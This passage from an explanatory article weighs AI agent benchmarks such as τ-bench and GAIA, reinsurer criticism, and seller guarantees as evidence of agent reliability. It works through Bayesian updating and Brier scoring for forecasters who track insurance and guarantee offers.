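The newest models' stated confidence is more accurate, but that may not help the shop decide which answers to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right is accurate on average, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Models' ability to tell likely successes from likely failures generally improved on τ-bench, the customer service test, but not on GAIA, the test for general assistants.

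Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one score and report safety separately, because a good average could hide a rare disaster. On τ-bench, the most common violation for every model was an incorrect charge or refund. An insurer covering a shop that uses one of these models could learn this from the test before anyone makes a claim.

Benchmarks gave an earlier warning about the reliability of AI agents than insurance claims did. Trout and colleagues tell insurers that agents' capability is growing faster than their consistency, robustness and predictability, which Rabanser and colleagues measure. Insurers could hardly have learned this from claims because, as Xu and colleagues point out, AI agents have no history of closed claims yet.

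But these tests are far too small to measure the failure rates that insurers care about. Even if a model succeeded in all 130 of its τ-bench runs, its true failure rate could be 2.3%, which is 460 times that of the shop's agent. Even that figure assumes that repeating a task is as informative as trying a new one.

Extending the time-horizon curve doesn't solve the problem. If 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons and the same curve continues, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would reach a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 only on tasks that take an expert about two seconds. There is no good reason to trust the curve that far beyond the data.

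Errors in a benchmark can also be mistaken for an agent's failures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Models scored much better on the corrected set. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adds that agents' rankings can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and who or what judges the answers.

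### Gallagher Re's criticism

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argued in June 2026 that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose", in a report quoted by Proeve. According to Global Reinsurance's summary of the main argument, benchmarks score a model's capability on fixed tasks, which helps compare models under controlled conditions, but they don't fully capture its behaviour in ambiguous situations. Mixides (2026), in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*, reports the related criticism that evaluations prioritise measured performance over how a model operates in the real world.

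Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) describes how underwriters may have to price the risk of a model that no independent tester can examine, which would leave them relying on the developer's own results. Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, prompted the report.

Benchmarks may even make correlated losses more likely. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, argues that developers who optimize for the same narrow scores may produce models that behave alike. If two models share a weakness, a business that switches from one to the other gains no protection against it, and an insurer with customers on both has a less varied portfolio than it thinks. A benchmark that tests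 one model at a time can't detect that the weakness is shared.

Gallagher Re advises insurers, so it may gain from demand for better testing methods, but its criticism matches what Rabanser and colleagues found. The firm still supports testing. Pocock calls robust evaluation a critical foundation for AI insurance, though he says the methods must "evolve significantly". Trout and colleagues are more optimistic and would already use tests to set prices.

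Proeve says that settling the question would take evidence that a test result predicts how often losses happen, how much they cost, and how they add up across many customers. No public study had demonstrated this when Proeve wrote. The comparison of agents with good and poor scores, which needs about 70 claims, would begin to show whether test results predict how often losses happen.

An insurer setting a premium has to know roughly whether an agent fails once in 2,000 conversations or once in 20,000. A forecaster predicting which of two agents will do better, or whether next year's will improve, can use a test that ranks agents correctly even if its failure rates are wrong. Benchmarks are often good enough for that, and they are available within days of a model's release.

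Insurance prices have so far provided little early evidence of AI reliability compared with benchmarks. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial" and says that many technology companies add an AI clause to a standard policy priced on revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims. Of these signals, a seller's guarantee is the most likely to appear as early as a benchmark, because the seller can base it on private data and announce it on launch day.

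### How much an offer should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how far a guarantee or policy should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a new agent meets a reliability target, such as fewer than one costly mistake in 10,000 conversations. The seller then offers a guarantee. The forecaster judges that 60% of sellers whose agents meet the target would make such an offer, and 30% of those whose agents don't. (These likelihoods are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.) The offer is twice as likely if the agent meets the target, so the forecaster doubles the odds:

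*(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.60 / 0.30) = 0.857, and 0.857 / 1.857 = 46%*

The guarantee raises the forecast from 30% to 46%, so the agent is still slightly more likely to miss the target than to meet it.

If the seller had been expected to decide by now and had offered nothing, the chance that the agent is good would fall to 20%, because by the same figures sellers of good agents make no offer 40% of the time and sellers of weak ones 70% of the time.

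The ratio of the two likelihoods should depend on the terms. For an expensive promise with few exclusions, a forecaster might use a ratio of 5, which raises the forecast to 68%. If every competitor already makes the same offer, a ratio of 1.2 may be more realistic, and the forecast rises only to 34%. The ratio can even be below 1 if weak sellers have more to gain from an offer, as Hyundai may have had in 1998.

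A forecaster should avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a good test result triples the odds, raising the forecast from 30% to 56%, and an insurer then offers a low premium based on that result. Tripling the odds again for the premium would raise the forecast to 79%, but it should stay close to 56% because the premium adds only what the insurer knew beyond the test result.

Even a short usage record can be stronger evidence than an offer. Suppose agents that meet the target make one costly mistake per 20,000 conversations, and those that miss it make one per 5,000. The chance of no mistakes in 10,000 conversations is 61% for the first kind and 14% for the second, a ratio of about 4.5. A record with no mistakes would raise the forecast that the agent meets the target from 30% to 66%, provided the conversations were typical and somebody had checked them for mistakes.

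### What to record about an offer

To choose a likelihood ratio, and to learn later whether it was reasonable, a forecaster should write down the terms when the offer appears:

- the limit, compared with the cost of a serious failure and with what the seller earns from each customer
- how long the cover lasts, and which version of the system it applies to
- the exclusions, and who decides whether one applies
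- the source of the data behind the offer: claims, usage records, private tests or published scores
- who keeps the loss after any insurance or reinsurance
- later changes to the price or terms, along with any change in the software or in how much people use it

Later changes to a guarantee can be more useful than the original offer, because a company that renews one after a year knows what the first year cost. At launch, it may have had only test results.

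Forecasters can turn this into questions with definite answers. BYD's guarantee for its urban driving system, for example, applies to new cars bought before 28 May 2027:

*By 30 June 2027, will BYD announce that private cars bought in China on or after 28 May 2027 get at least one year of cover for the urban system, with no payout limit and no separate charge?*

Renewing the guarantee would suggest that BYD found the first year's claims affordable, though it might also renew to protect its sales. BYD could end the guarantee because claims were expensive or because it had stopped attracting buyers.

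Another question concerns the data that forecasters most lack:

*By 31 December 2027, will any insurer publish both the number of claims it has paid under policies that name AI agents and the number of tasks those agents performed, for the same period of at least six months?*

The answer is "no" if the insurer publishes only a loss ratio, or if the two figures cover different customers.

A forecaster can use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, to check whether a signal improved a forecast. In the guarantee example, the forecaster could record 30% before the offer and 46% after it. If the agent meets the target, the score falls from 0.49 to 0.29, which is an improvement because lower scores are better. If the agent misses the target, the score rises from 0.09 to 0.21, so the guarantee made the forecast worse. One result proves little, but after several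 dozen offers the forecaster could compare the average scores before and after the offers and replace the illustrative likelihoods with observed ones.
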